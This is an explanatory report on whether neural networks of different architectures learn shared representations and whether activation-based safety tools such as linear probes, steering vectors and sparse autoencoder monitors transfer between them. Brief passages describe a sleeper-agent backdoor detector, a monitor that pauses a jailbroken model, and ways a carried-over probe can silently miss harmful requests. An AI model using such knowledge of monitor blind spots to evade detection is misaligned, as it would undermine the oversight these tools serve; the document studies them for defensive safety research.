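# Do different neural network architectures learn the same representations, and would safety tools carry over to a new one?

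## What is a shared representation, and why would a safety tool depend on one?

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by weights set during training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers passed between layers are the network's activations. The list a layer produces for an input is the network's *representation* of that input at that layer. This list is a vector, so we can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, typically a few thousand in a language model.

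Two networks share a representation to the extent that they arrange the same inputs in the same way. For example, if one network places a question about poisons near a question about explosives and far from a bread recipe, the other does too. Their individual activation values can differ, and usually do when the networks are trained separately. Researchers measure this similarity with several scores, including centered kernel alignment (CKA).

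Safety researchers care whether architectures share representations because some safety tools work on a model's activations instead of its written output, and most of those tools were developed on a single architecture, the transformer. *Architecture* means the fixed wiring of a network, as distinct from its learned weights, training data and training objective. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) gives a practical reason to look beyond transformers: newer recurrent networks had caught up with transformers of equal size at language modelling, so future systems might have a quite different design.

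### How the main architectures pass information along

Most current designs have one thing in common. A layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

h_new = h_old + layer(h_old)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream*. Every layer of a transformer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back through another. The stream itself does no computing, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

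A **convolutional network**, the older standard for images, slides small grids of weights called filters across the picture. Each filter takes a weighted sum of the pixels under it, producing a map of where some local pattern occurs. Pooling layers shrink the maps, so later filters respond to larger areas of the picture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, reports that early layers of one well-known network detected edges and deeper ones detected more complex patterns. The network carries nothing over from one image to the next, so all the information is in the current stack of maps. ResNets are convolutional networks with a residual stream that, unlike a transformer's, passes through nonlinear functions along the way.

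A **transformer** cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate residual stream for each one. Two kinds of component add their outputs to these streams. An MLP block, a small two-layer network, processes each token's vector by itself. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a "query" from the current token, compares it with a "key" from every token so far, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of those tokens' "values" to the current stream. During text generation, the model stores the keys and values in a cache, so its memory has an entry for every past token and grows with the text. A vision transformer works the same way on an image, treating each patch of the image as a token. It processes all the patches together, so it doesn't need a cache. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of vision transformers,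 describes the residual stream with the same running sum of attention and MLP outputs.

Modern **recurrent** language models replace the growing cache with a *recurrent state* in each layer, a fixed-size memory that the layer updates at every token and reads later. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for Mamba, where each layer combines information across tokens using a short convolution over the last few tokens and a state that covers longer ranges. How much the state forgets depends on the input. RWKV alternates a time-mixing module, which updates the state, with a channel-mixing module that does roughly the job of an MLP. Its state was a vector in version 4 and became a set of matrices in version 5. In both Mamba and RWKV, each layer's output is still added to a residual stream.

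Gated DeltaNet, from Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, makes it easiest to see what such a memory does. Its state S is a matrix that stores values v under keys k. At token t the update is

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The bracket erases part of what the matrix already held under the current key, and the last term writes the new value there. β sets how complete the replacement is. α lies between 0 and 1 and fades the whole memory, and a value near 0 wipes it. To look something up, the layer multiplies S by a query. S stays the same size however long the text is, and *STEPQuant* (2026) contrasts this with attention. The fixed size limits how many keys the matrix can hold before entries collide. In retrieval tests by Yang and colleagues, a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters found a long identifier hidden in filler text 86.6% of the time at about 1,000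 tokens and 27.6% at 4,000.

The location of the memory matters for safety tools because a tool that reads only the residual stream at the current token can access only what the layer has fetched from the state so far, which may be much less than the state contains.

### Three tools that work on activations

A **linear probe** is a classifier with one weight per activation:

score = w·h

Here h is the representation at a chosen layer and w is a vector of the same length. A score above a threshold counts as a detection. To find w, researchers run labelled examples through the model, record h for each, and adjust w until the scores separate the positives from the negatives.

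Google DeepMind uses probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained theirs on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the findings informed the probes that the company has since deployed in its user-facing models. The attraction is price. The model computes h anyway, so the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth of what it costs to have a second language model read the same prompt. (The probes they selected are more elaborate than a single weighted sum, because existing designs struggled with long prompts.)

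A **steering vector** changes behaviour instead of detecting it. One takes the average activation over examples that show the behaviour, subtracts the average over examples that don't, and adds the difference to h while the model runs:

v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α reverses its direction. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient blames stress. The fix uses pairs of texts, one in which the speaker keeps to an assessment under pressure and one in which the speaker gives way. Subtracting the average activations for the second kind of text from those for the first gives a vector that, when added at each step of generation, makes the model less likely to back down. In a recurrent model, the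 same subtraction also works on the recurrent state, with s in place of h, which Paulo and colleagues call state steering.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) breaks h up into parts without anyone having said in advance what the parts should be. It has an encoder, a sparse code z and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b), ĥ = W_dec z

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training penalises both the error between h and its reconstruction ĥ and the total size of the entries in z, so only a few entries are active for any one input. Each column of W_dec is one "feature", a direction in activation space. The dictionary has many more features than the activations have dimensions. Wang and colleagues used 24,576 features for activations with 768 dimensions. After training, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature.

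An SAE can serve as a safety monitor that covers many concepts at once. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical monitor that pauses a jailbroken model when features for explosives activate features for potassium nitrate. They list false alarms and the large number of features among the unsolved problems.

All three tools treat a concept as a direction in activation space. A good deal of evidence supports this, but there are counterexamples, so the survey describes it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

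### The same information in different coordinates

Suppose two networks each represent a prompt with two numbers. In network A, the first number is positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones, and the second tracks the prompt's length. Network B has the same points, rotated by 90 degrees, so (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B.

| Prompt | Point in A | Point in B | Copied probe (1, 0) on B | Refitted probe (0, 1) on B |
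|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful, long | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | −2 | 1 |
| harmful, short | (1, −2) | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| harmless, long | (−1, 2) | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| harmless, short | (−1, −2) | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 |

The probe w = (1, 0) classifies harmfulness perfectly on network A. When the same numbers are used on network B, the probe sorts the prompts by length and gets harmfulness right half the time, which is chance. B still contains the same information as A. The distance between any two prompts is the same in both networks, and a probe fitted on B's own activations, w = (0, 1), also classifies harmfulness perfectly.

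Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a real transformer behaves the same if one rotates its residual stream and adjusts every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that, for an idealised class of networks, any invertible change of coordinates gives an equivalent network, even if the change mixes every coordinate with every other.

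In practice the coordinates are not entirely arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, confirmed that training gives some axes special significance and tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each dimension separately. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the geometry is organised around such axes in every model tested. This helps little with copying a probe from one network to another, because nothing makes axis 12 of the first correspond to axis 12 of the second.

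Often w can't be copied from one model to another because their residual streams have different widths. Qwen2.5-3B's is 2,048 numbers wide and Llama-3.1-8B's is 4,096, so a w from the first can't be multiplied by an h from the second.

Copying a probe can work when one model descends from the other. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took probes for harmful requests from base models in four families and applied them to two kinds of successor, a distilled reasoning model and a chat model. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as they had on the base models, although the relevant direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. A turn of that size can leave a probe useful because two directions 35 degrees apart still have a cosine of 0.82, whereas the quarter turn in the table brings it to zero. Networks trained from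 separate random weights have no shared starting point to keep their axes close.

### Refitting and carrying over

There are therefore two ways to get a tool onto a new model, and they need different things.

*Refitting* means training the probe, steering vector or SAE dictionary from scratch on the new model's activations. This requires access to those activations, and someone has to choose a layer and check the result. A probe or steering vector also needs labeled examples. An SAE can be trained without labels, but it needs a large body of text, and someone then has to name its features.

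The work needed to label examples depends on the concept, and sometimes it is small. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model with a planted backdoor, in which researchers fitted a detector on contrast pairs as simple as answering yes or no to "Are you doing something dangerous?" The detector identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that it nearly always scored a triggered input above an ordinary one. But the researchers could check the detector only because they already knew about the backdoor. If a new model has a hidden behaviour, researchers may have no confirmed examples of it to test a detector on.

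*Carrying over* means moving a tool already fitted on one model to another through a map between their activations, with no new concept labels. This requires activations from both models on the same inputs, though a stored record is enough for the old model. In the two-dimensional example, any two prompts whose points do not lie on one line through the origin are enough to work out the quarter turn. Applying that turn to the probe (1, 0) gives (0, 1), the right probe for B, without anyone saying which prompts were harmful. Fitting a general linear map between spaces of several thousand dimensions takes at least that many independent inputs, and more when the match is inexact.

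*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each input by its angles to a fixed set of anchor inputs instead of fitting a map. With 300 anchors, as in most of the paper's tests, the description has 300 numbers whatever the width of the model, so a probe trained on it in one model can run unchanged on another. The anchors need no labels on the new model, but both models must process the same ones.

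If a tool carries over to a new network without refitting, the two networks must share at least the part of the representation that the tool uses. A refitted probe doesn't depend directly on a shared representation. When it works, the concept is readable somewhere in the new network's space, which could be true even if that space resembled no other network's. A shared representation is at most a reason to expect, before refitting, that the concept will be there.

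This report tests the argument that safety tools will work on an architecture nobody has yet studied, because the tools operate on representations and networks of different designs converge on similar representations as they improve. The best-known form of the convergence claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024).

A safety tool could work on a new architecture either by being refitted to it or by carrying over from the old one, and convergence between networks does not support both equally. Barez and colleagues distinguish strong universality, where the representations themselves approach a common form, from weak universality, where networks arrive at similar algorithms but encode them differently. Only strong universality would give much reason to expect methods to transfer readily between models. Even then, a probe uses one direction out of thousands,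 and two networks with nearly the same representations could still differ along that direction. A similarity score averaged over the whole space might barely reflect the difference.

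## How is similarity between two networks measured, and what does a score prove?

To compute any of the common similarity measures, a researcher runs the same n inputs through both networks and records each input's representation at one layer of each network. The representations form the rows of two matrices, X for one network and Y for the other. Each matrix has n rows and one column for each dimension of that network's representation. The researcher then subtracts each column's mean, so that only differences between inputs count.

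### Five measures

**Linear CKA** compares two tables of similarities. XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of inputs in one network, and YYᵀ holds the same for the other. CKA treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, showed how to get the same number from the activations directly:

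CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The score is 1 when the two tables are proportional and 0 when no coordinate of X correlates with any coordinate of Y. Rotating a network's activations leaves every dot product unchanged, and multiplying them all by one number rescales the whole table, so neither affects the score, but stretching one direction more than the others does.

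**CCA** (canonical correlation analysis) looks for matching directions. It finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly, then the best pair uncorrelated with those, and so on. One common score averages the squares of the correlations ρ:

CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²) / p

where p is the width of the narrower network. Any invertible linear map of either space, including one that stretches or shears it, leaves the score unchanged, because the weights can undo the map.

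A similarity measure that ignores all invertible linear maps is usually uninformative when the representations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. The n points representing the inputs are then usually linearly independent, and an invertible map can take them to any other n independent points. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure must therefore give the same value for all of these representations. If two language models with 4,096-dimensional representations were compared on only 1,000 prompts, every canonical correlation would equal 1, whatever the models had learned.

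**Procrustes distance** turns one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the gap that remains:

d(X, Y) = min over R of ‖X − YR‖

R can be any rotation or reflection, and the researcher adds columns of zeros to the narrower network so that the widths match. Overall scale matters unless the researcher first rescales both clouds to the same size.

**Mutual kNN** compares neighbourhoods. Write N_X(i) for the k inputs closest to input i in one network, and N_Y(i) for the k closest in the other:

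mKNN(X, Y) = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Mutual kNN depends only on the order of the distances between representations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two models can order all distances the same way, and so pass a test based on mutual kNN, but fail one based on CKA because one model's distances are a nonlinear function of the other's.

**Stitching** tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher feeds the output of network A's early layers through a small map T into network B's late layers:

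output(x) = B_late(T(A_early(x)))

Model stitching connects the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B through a map, T. Training changes only T, not the networks. If the combined network performs about as well as B alone, A and B count as compatible at the layer where they are joined. The kinds of map allowed for T determine which differences between the networks stitching ignores.

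| Measure | Rotation | Equal scaling of everything | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | ignored | ignored | counts |
| CCA | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Procrustes distance | ignored | counts, unless sizes are equalised first | counts |
| Mutual kNN | ignored | ignored | counts |
| Stitching, T any linear map plus a constant | ignored | ignored | ignored |

Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore stretching. Stretching, like any invertible change of coordinates, need not alter what a network computes. But Kornblith and colleagues argue that it affects training, because gradient descent learns high-variance directions first, and that separately trained networks tend to agree on which directions are large. The argument seems weaker for refitted probes, to the extent that a new probe can undo a stretch by changing its weights. It can't do so freely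 if training penalises large weights or noise drowns out the small directions.

### From similarity to linear probes

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connected these scores to probes. Take a list z with one target value for each of M inputs, for example +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one. Fit the best linear readout of z from each network, which gives two lists of predictions, Xw and Yv. Their dot product is large when both networks give strong readouts that agree. "Best" here means that w maximises

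(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The last term is a penalty, and G determines what it penalizes. If G is a multiple of the identity matrix, the term penalizes all squared weights equally. If G is the covariance matrix of X, the term penalizes the size of the predictions, and the solution is the ordinary least-squares fit.

The dot product can be averaged over many targets whose values are uncorrelated from one input to the next, as if a coin flip had labelled each input. Harvey and colleagues proved that, after normalisation, the version with a fixed penalty on weights equals linear CKA. For two networks of equal width, the least-squares version equals the mean squared canonical correlation. Both scores therefore measure how well the two networks' linear readouts agree on average. Procrustes distance is stricter. On suitably normalised representations, a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average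 gap between readouts, but the average gap can also be small when the Procrustes distance is large, if the networks differ slightly along very many directions.

A safety probe has one target, and a high average score doesn't guarantee that two networks agree on it. Harvey and colleagues also worked out the agreement for the most and least favourable targets, and the average can be close to 1 even when the networks don't agree at all on the least favourable one. With CKA, low-variance directions also add almost nothing to the average, because reading them takes large weights and the penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the readout faint. A researcher who cares about a particular concept can instead set z to that concept's labels and compute the agreement for it alone. Both networks see the same inputs, so one set of labels is enough.

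### A near-perfect score without the concept

Suppose network X has two coordinates. One has variance 1, and network Y has it too. The other is +0.1 for harmful prompts and −0.1 for harmless ones, so with equal numbers of each its variance is 0.01. It is independent of the shared coordinate, and Y has nothing corresponding to it. Dividing every matrix product by the number of inputs, which cancels out of the score, gives:

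‖YᵀX‖² = 1² + 0² = 1

‖XᵀX‖ = √(1² + 0.01²) ≈ 1.00005

‖YᵀY‖ = 1

CKA ≈ 1 / 1.00005 ≈ 0.99995

A probe on X classifies every prompt correctly by checking the sign of the small coordinate, but no probe on Y, linear or nonlinear, can do better than guessing.

CCA does no better here. Its score is exactly 1, because it divides by the width of the narrower network, which is 1. If Y had a second coordinate of pure noise, the score would fall to 0.5, but only because CCA would be averaging over just two coordinates. Two networks with 1,000 coordinates each that matched on all but the concept would score 0.999. Mutual kNN does detect the difference in the small example. If the shared coordinate follows a bell curve, the score with 1,000 prompts and k = 10 is about 0.5, because nearly all of a prompt's neighbours in X share its label, while only about half of its neighbours in Y do. That advantage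 would fade in a realistic network, where variation along hundreds of other coordinates would outweigh a gap of 0.2.

Something similar happens with trained networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of these measures, describes an experiment in which researchers deleted principal components (the directions along which activations vary most, in order) from a representation. CKA between the original and the damaged version was still high after the model's accuracy had dropped by over 15 percent. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) offers an explanation. CKA depends on products of squared sizes, so large directions dominate and moderate differences barely affect the score. The paper also tested how well similarity scores matched networks' behavior. CKA tracked errors on unfamiliar data poorly, and Procrustes distance did well on most tasks.

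Procrustes distance can also miss differences between networks. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small digit classifiers with and without an extra loss term that pushed hidden units to specialise in single digits. The ordinary networks had an average CKA of 0.976 both with each other and with the specialised networks, and neither Procrustes nor a related measure distinguished the two groups. Yet the specialised networks routed information through more digit-specific pathways and were less accurate on heavily blurred images (28.2% against 31.8%).

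### A low score with every probe intact

The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Suppose X has 100 uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1, and Y is identical except that one coordinate is multiplied by 100. That coordinate has a variance of 10,000 in Y, and its covariance with the original coordinate in X is 100.

‖YᵀX‖² = 100² + 99 = 10,099

‖XᵀX‖ = √100 = 10

‖YᵀY‖ = √(10,000² + 99) ≈ 10,000

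CKA ≈ 10,099 / 100,000 ≈ 0.10

Yet every linear probe on X carries over exactly to Y if one weight is divided by 100. CCA ignores stretching, so its score is 1. Like CKA, Procrustes distance is misleading here. When both point clouds are scaled to unit size, the squared distance between them is about 1.6 out of a possible 2.

*Contravariance Theory* proves that two networks can compute the same function and still have a linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero. Copying hidden units is enough to cause this. For example, a network might have two uncorrelated hidden units of equal variance. One version of the network replaces the first unit with 100 copies and divides their outgoing weights by 100, which leaves the output unchanged. Another version does the same to the second unit. The linear CKA between these two versions is about 0.02.

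In the stretched network above, one direction has 99% of the variance. Training is unlikely to produce anything so neat, but lopsided variance is common in real language models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied the middle layers of ten language models and found that the direction with the most variance held between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the total. The cause is a few extremely large values, often at the first token of a text, that early layers write into the residual stream. These values lead attention heads to put more weight on those tokens.

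Delisle and Tan didn't compute CKA, but the arithmetic above still applies. If only one of two models has a dominant direction, CKA between them can be low even though everything else matches. If both have one and it is active on the same tokens, CKA can be close to 1 even though nothing else matches. The choice of tokens may therefore determine the score. Leaving out the first position cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. A dominant direction also makes sparse autoencoders look better than they are. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

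*Similarity of Neural Network Models* reports that moving one data point in one of two identical representations can also push CKA almost to zero, without making the classes harder to separate. Measures based on the ranking of distances are less sensitive to outliers. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) tested measures on pairs of representations that agreed on 98% of their points. It also proved bounds for its rank-based scores that depend only on the proportion of outliers, not on how far away they lie.

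### How much similarity arises by chance

Two networks with nothing in common don't usually score zero. Any coordinate of X has some accidental correlation with any coordinate of Y in a finite sample, and CKA adds up the squares of these correlations, so they can't cancel. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that for unrelated representations the chance level of CKA grows with the ratio of width d to sample size n. For two random clouds of the same width, spread evenly in all directions, it is roughly

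d / (n + d)

With 1,000 inputs, this gives 0.09 at a width of 100, 0.5 at 1,000 and 0.8 at 4,000. Real activations are spread unevenly, so they behave as if the width were smaller, but the problem is still serious when a study compares wide models on only about a thousand inputs.

The chance level of mutual kNN for n inputs is k/(n − 1), because that is the probability that any given other input is among k neighbours picked at random. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is just under 0.01. It doesn't depend on the width of the networks, which is a strong reason to prefer mutual kNN when comparing models of different sizes.

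Depth inflates scores too. Researchers seldom know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they often score every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is well above the average. Gröger and colleagues demonstrated this with mock models whose layers were random numbers and so had no real similarity. The highest CKA score still rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128.

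For CKA there is a specific remedy, an estimator that removes the bias and can go below zero. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends it particularly for comparisons with brain recordings, where samples are small. Gröger and colleagues' remedy works for any of the scores. They shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input's representation in one network is paired with some other input's representation in the other, and recompute the score. Repeating this a few hundred times shows what scores arise without any real correspondence. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

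(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero when the original score is below τ. For a best-of-all-layers score, they apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and take the best again, so the baseline includes the effect of searching. Much of the apparent convergence between large models in CKA disappeared under this correction, while the convergence in mutual kNN remained.

Shuffling corrects only for chance. The score of 0.99995 in the example with the missing concept would stay high after this correction, because the networks really do share their large coordinate. Two networks trained on similar pictures should also easily beat chance, so a stricter comparison is with a second copy of the same architecture. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) treated one vision network as an unknown system and tested whether similarity scores could identify its architecture from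 six candidates, including convolutional networks, a recurrent network and a vision transformer. With CKA, the right architecture scored highest for the targets tested, but some wrong ones scored nearly as high. Linear regression from one network's activations to the other's sometimes gave the wrong answer, matching layers of a ResNet to a recurrent network. A high score between two architectures could therefore mean that they have converged, or that the measure isn't sensitive enough to tell them apart.

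### Why a successful stitch can mislead

A working stitch does not prove that two networks share information, even though stitching seems to avoid these problems by testing whether a representation works. Researchers have often made that inference, but Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built cases in which it fails. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) supports an inference in the other direction, showing that agreement between similarity tables of the kind CKA compares limits the error of a stitched network.

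In one experiment, researchers trained one network to name the colour of plain coloured images and another to read greyscale handwritten digits. They joined the front of the colour network to the back of the digit network and trained the connection between them, the stitch, to turn each colour into a digit label. The combined network reached 100% accuracy on colours, against 99.0% for the digit network on its own task, although none of the colour images contained a digit. The researchers then replaced the front network with clusters of random noise, made by drawing ten random vectors and scattering noise around each one, and treated each cluster as a class. These clusters could also be stitched into the digit network. With a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy on the noise clusters was only 4.8% when they entered before the first block of layers,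 but 96.6% before the third block and 100% at later points.

Another of their results is weaker evidence. They stitched the front of an ImageNet network to the back of a birdsong classifier, and the combined network sorted photographs into ten classes with 88.4% accuracy, compared with the birdsong network's 78.0% on birdsong. The combined network beat 78.0% only when the join came just before the final linear layer, where so little of the birdsong network is left that the experiment amounts to training a new linear classifier on the ImageNet features.

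Smith and colleagues argue that stitching needs little more than well-separated clusters. Ten cluster centres in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost always linearly independent, so a linear map can send each centre to where the receiving network represents any one of its ten classes. The labels used to train the stitch determine which cluster goes to which class. The same algebra makes CCA useless when a network has more neurons than the sample has inputs. Smith and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they spread the noise clusters out, which supports their explanation. They could also stitch a network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that it classified images of a 7 as 8. This was easiest in the later layers.

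One answer is to be more exact about what a stitch establishes. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, start from the information about a task Y that a limited set of predictors V can extract from a representation Z:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction error (measured as cross-entropy) that predictors in V can reach without Z, and H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest they can reach with Z. If A stitches into B without loss, then A contains all the task-relevant information in B that the permitted maps can extract. B may still lack much of the information in A. For example, a layer's input always stitches into its output, because the layer itself is the map, but the reverse often fails because the layer has discarded information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require a good stitch in both directions.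 Across 12,459 comparisons between layers of trained image classifiers, the two directions often gave quite different results.

Two-way stitching would detect a network that has only part of the information another has. It wouldn't reliably distinguish a network that recognises colours from one that recognises digits on data where each digit always has its own background colour, because both predict the label perfectly. Smith and colleagues did get stitches to work in both directions on such data, at some layers. On Almudévar and Ortega's account, the two networks are equivalent only for predicting that label on that data. Equivalence on a detailed task guarantees equivalence on any coarser task derived from it. The most detailed task is reconstructing the input, which a network that had discarded the digits would fail. The account makes the claim of equivalence precise, but the researcher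 must still choose the task and the permitted maps. Almudévar and Ortega also compared networks only within the same broad type and left out transformers, so their measurements don't show how far the account holds across architectures.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, change the data used to train the stitch. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the front network represents the result almost exactly as it represents the image. The second network can still represent the two images differently if it relies on different features. They then train the stitch on these artificial images, with the second network's response to each one as the target, and test it on real images. If the two networks are insensitive to different features, the targets are wrong for the real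 images and the stitch fails.

In the main test by Athanasiadis and colleagues, the front network had learned to classify pictures from a coloured pixel added to each one, and the back network had learned from the pictures themselves. The two scored as highly similar in the deep layers under ordinary stitching. With the new training data, their agreement quickly dropped to chance, while two networks that differed only in their random starting weights kept much more of their agreement. Small vision transformers gave similar results. The researchers studied only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check such a method against.

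Carrying a probe from one model to another is a kind of stitching, with the probe as the receiving network. The map between the models is fitted without concept labels, so it avoids the arbitrary pairing of clusters that labels allowed in Smith and colleagues' work. The choice of inputs can still mislead it. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that ordinary stitches relied on planted pixels even when they were trained without labels, only to match one network's activations to the other's. Similarly, if every harmful request in the text used to fit a map mentioned weapons, the map could align one model's direction for weapons with the other's direction for harm. The carried probe would then look accurate on similar text but miss a request for help with fraud.

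## How alike are convolutional networks and vision transformers?

Convolutional networks and vision transformers make a good first test because they do the same job about equally well but combine information across an image differently. An early convolutional filter covers only a small area of pixels, whereas an attention head in the first layer of a vision transformer can draw on any part of the image. When trained on the same photographs, the two develop similar representations through much of their depth. But the matching layers are at different depths, and the transformer's last layers have no close match in the convolutional network.

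### The layer-by-layer comparison

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) made the first major comparison in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* They compared two ResNets, one with 50 layers and a wider one with 152, with four vision transformers of different sizes. They trained most of the networks on JFT-300M, a dataset of about 300 million images, and some on the much smaller ImageNet.

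They then computed CKA for every pair of layers, counting the intermediate outputs inside each block as layers. They computed each score from 10,240 images and averaged it over 20 repeats. Their estimator corrects for small samples, so chance similarity between wide layers is unlikely to explain the high scores.

The two designs showed quite different patterns of similarity between layers of the same network. A ResNet's layers fell into stages, with high similarity within a stage and low similarity between early and late stages. A vision transformer's layers were much more uniform, and even its lower and higher layers were fairly similar to each other.

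The lower half of the ResNet matched roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer, and the upper half matched roughly the next third. The transformer's final third was less similar to every ResNet layer. In one pairing, the lowest 60 or so ResNet layers matched the lowest 25 or so transformer layers, and in a pairing of larger models, about 100 matched about 30.

The *class token* probably causes the mismatch in the last layers. Most vision transformers add this token to the ones that represent image patches, and classify the image from its final vector. Raghu and colleagues think that the last layers mainly work on this token. A ResNet has no such token and instead averages its features over all positions. The low CKA scores alone don't show that the transformer's last layers lack information that the ResNet has.

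### Where the differences come from

Raghu and colleagues measured each attention head's average distance to the patches it draws on, weighted by attention. In the lowest layers of the transformers trained on JFT-300M, some heads drew on nearby patches and others on the whole image. The researchers grouped heads from the first block, from most local to most global, and compared each group's output with early ResNet layers. CKA similarity fell steadily as the distance grew, so the heads that work most like convolutions also produced the features most similar to the ResNet's.

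Large transformers needed a lot of data to develop those local heads. When trained on ImageNet alone, the two largest models did not learn local attention in their early layers and performed much worse. A smaller transformer learned it even from ImageNet. A convolutional network doesn't have to learn it, because its early layers can only combine information from nearby pixels.

Later work found that transformers do not simply go from local to global, and that the order depends on training, not just architecture. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared vision transformers of the same size trained with six different methods. In all six, the first layers had more global heads, and the average attention distance then dropped around layers 3 to 6. After that, it rose again in models trained with labels, with captions or by *contrastive* learning, where a model learns to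 recognise two altered views of the same image. It stayed lower in models trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an image.

Walmer and colleagues also found, in every model, heads that attend to a position at a fixed offset from the current patch, such as the patch directly to its left. These heads give a transformer a way to check for two features side by side, which a convolutional filter can do without being trained to.

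The transformer's uniformity comes instead from the skip connections that form its residual stream. Raghu and colleagues found that the vector already in the stream was much larger, relative to what each layer adds, in the transformer than in the ResNet. They then trained transformers without the skip connections in one block. The layers before that block had little similarity to the layers after it, and performance fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network.

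The amount of training data mattered mostly for the later layers. A transformer trained on 3% of JFT-300M had early layers very similar to those of one trained on the full dataset, but the later layers needed much more data to reach the same representations, especially in the larger model.

Raghu and colleagues also ran a preliminary comparison with the MLP-Mixer, which combines information across patches using small feedforward networks instead of convolution or attention. Its representations were more like the transformer's than the ResNet's. This is some evidence that early access to the whole image matters more than attention itself, but it comes from only one additional architecture.

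### Can one network use the other's features?

Stitching should give a more practical answer than CKA, but the best-known results do not join one architecture to another. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) joined ResNets to ResNets and vision transformers to vision transformers. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be joined at any layer with at most 3% extra error. For ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, one with labels and one without, the figure was 5%. An untrained front network did badly, so the connecting map alone does not explain the low error.

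Bansal and colleagues warned that stitching two different architectures together is tricky and requires choosing the map between them carefully. One difficulty is that a ResNet's feature maps shrink with depth while the number of channels grows, whereas a standard vision transformer keeps the same number of tokens and the same width throughout. The map must therefore rearrange positions as well as mix channels, and a successful stitch is weaker evidence that the two networks' representations are alike when the map is more flexible.

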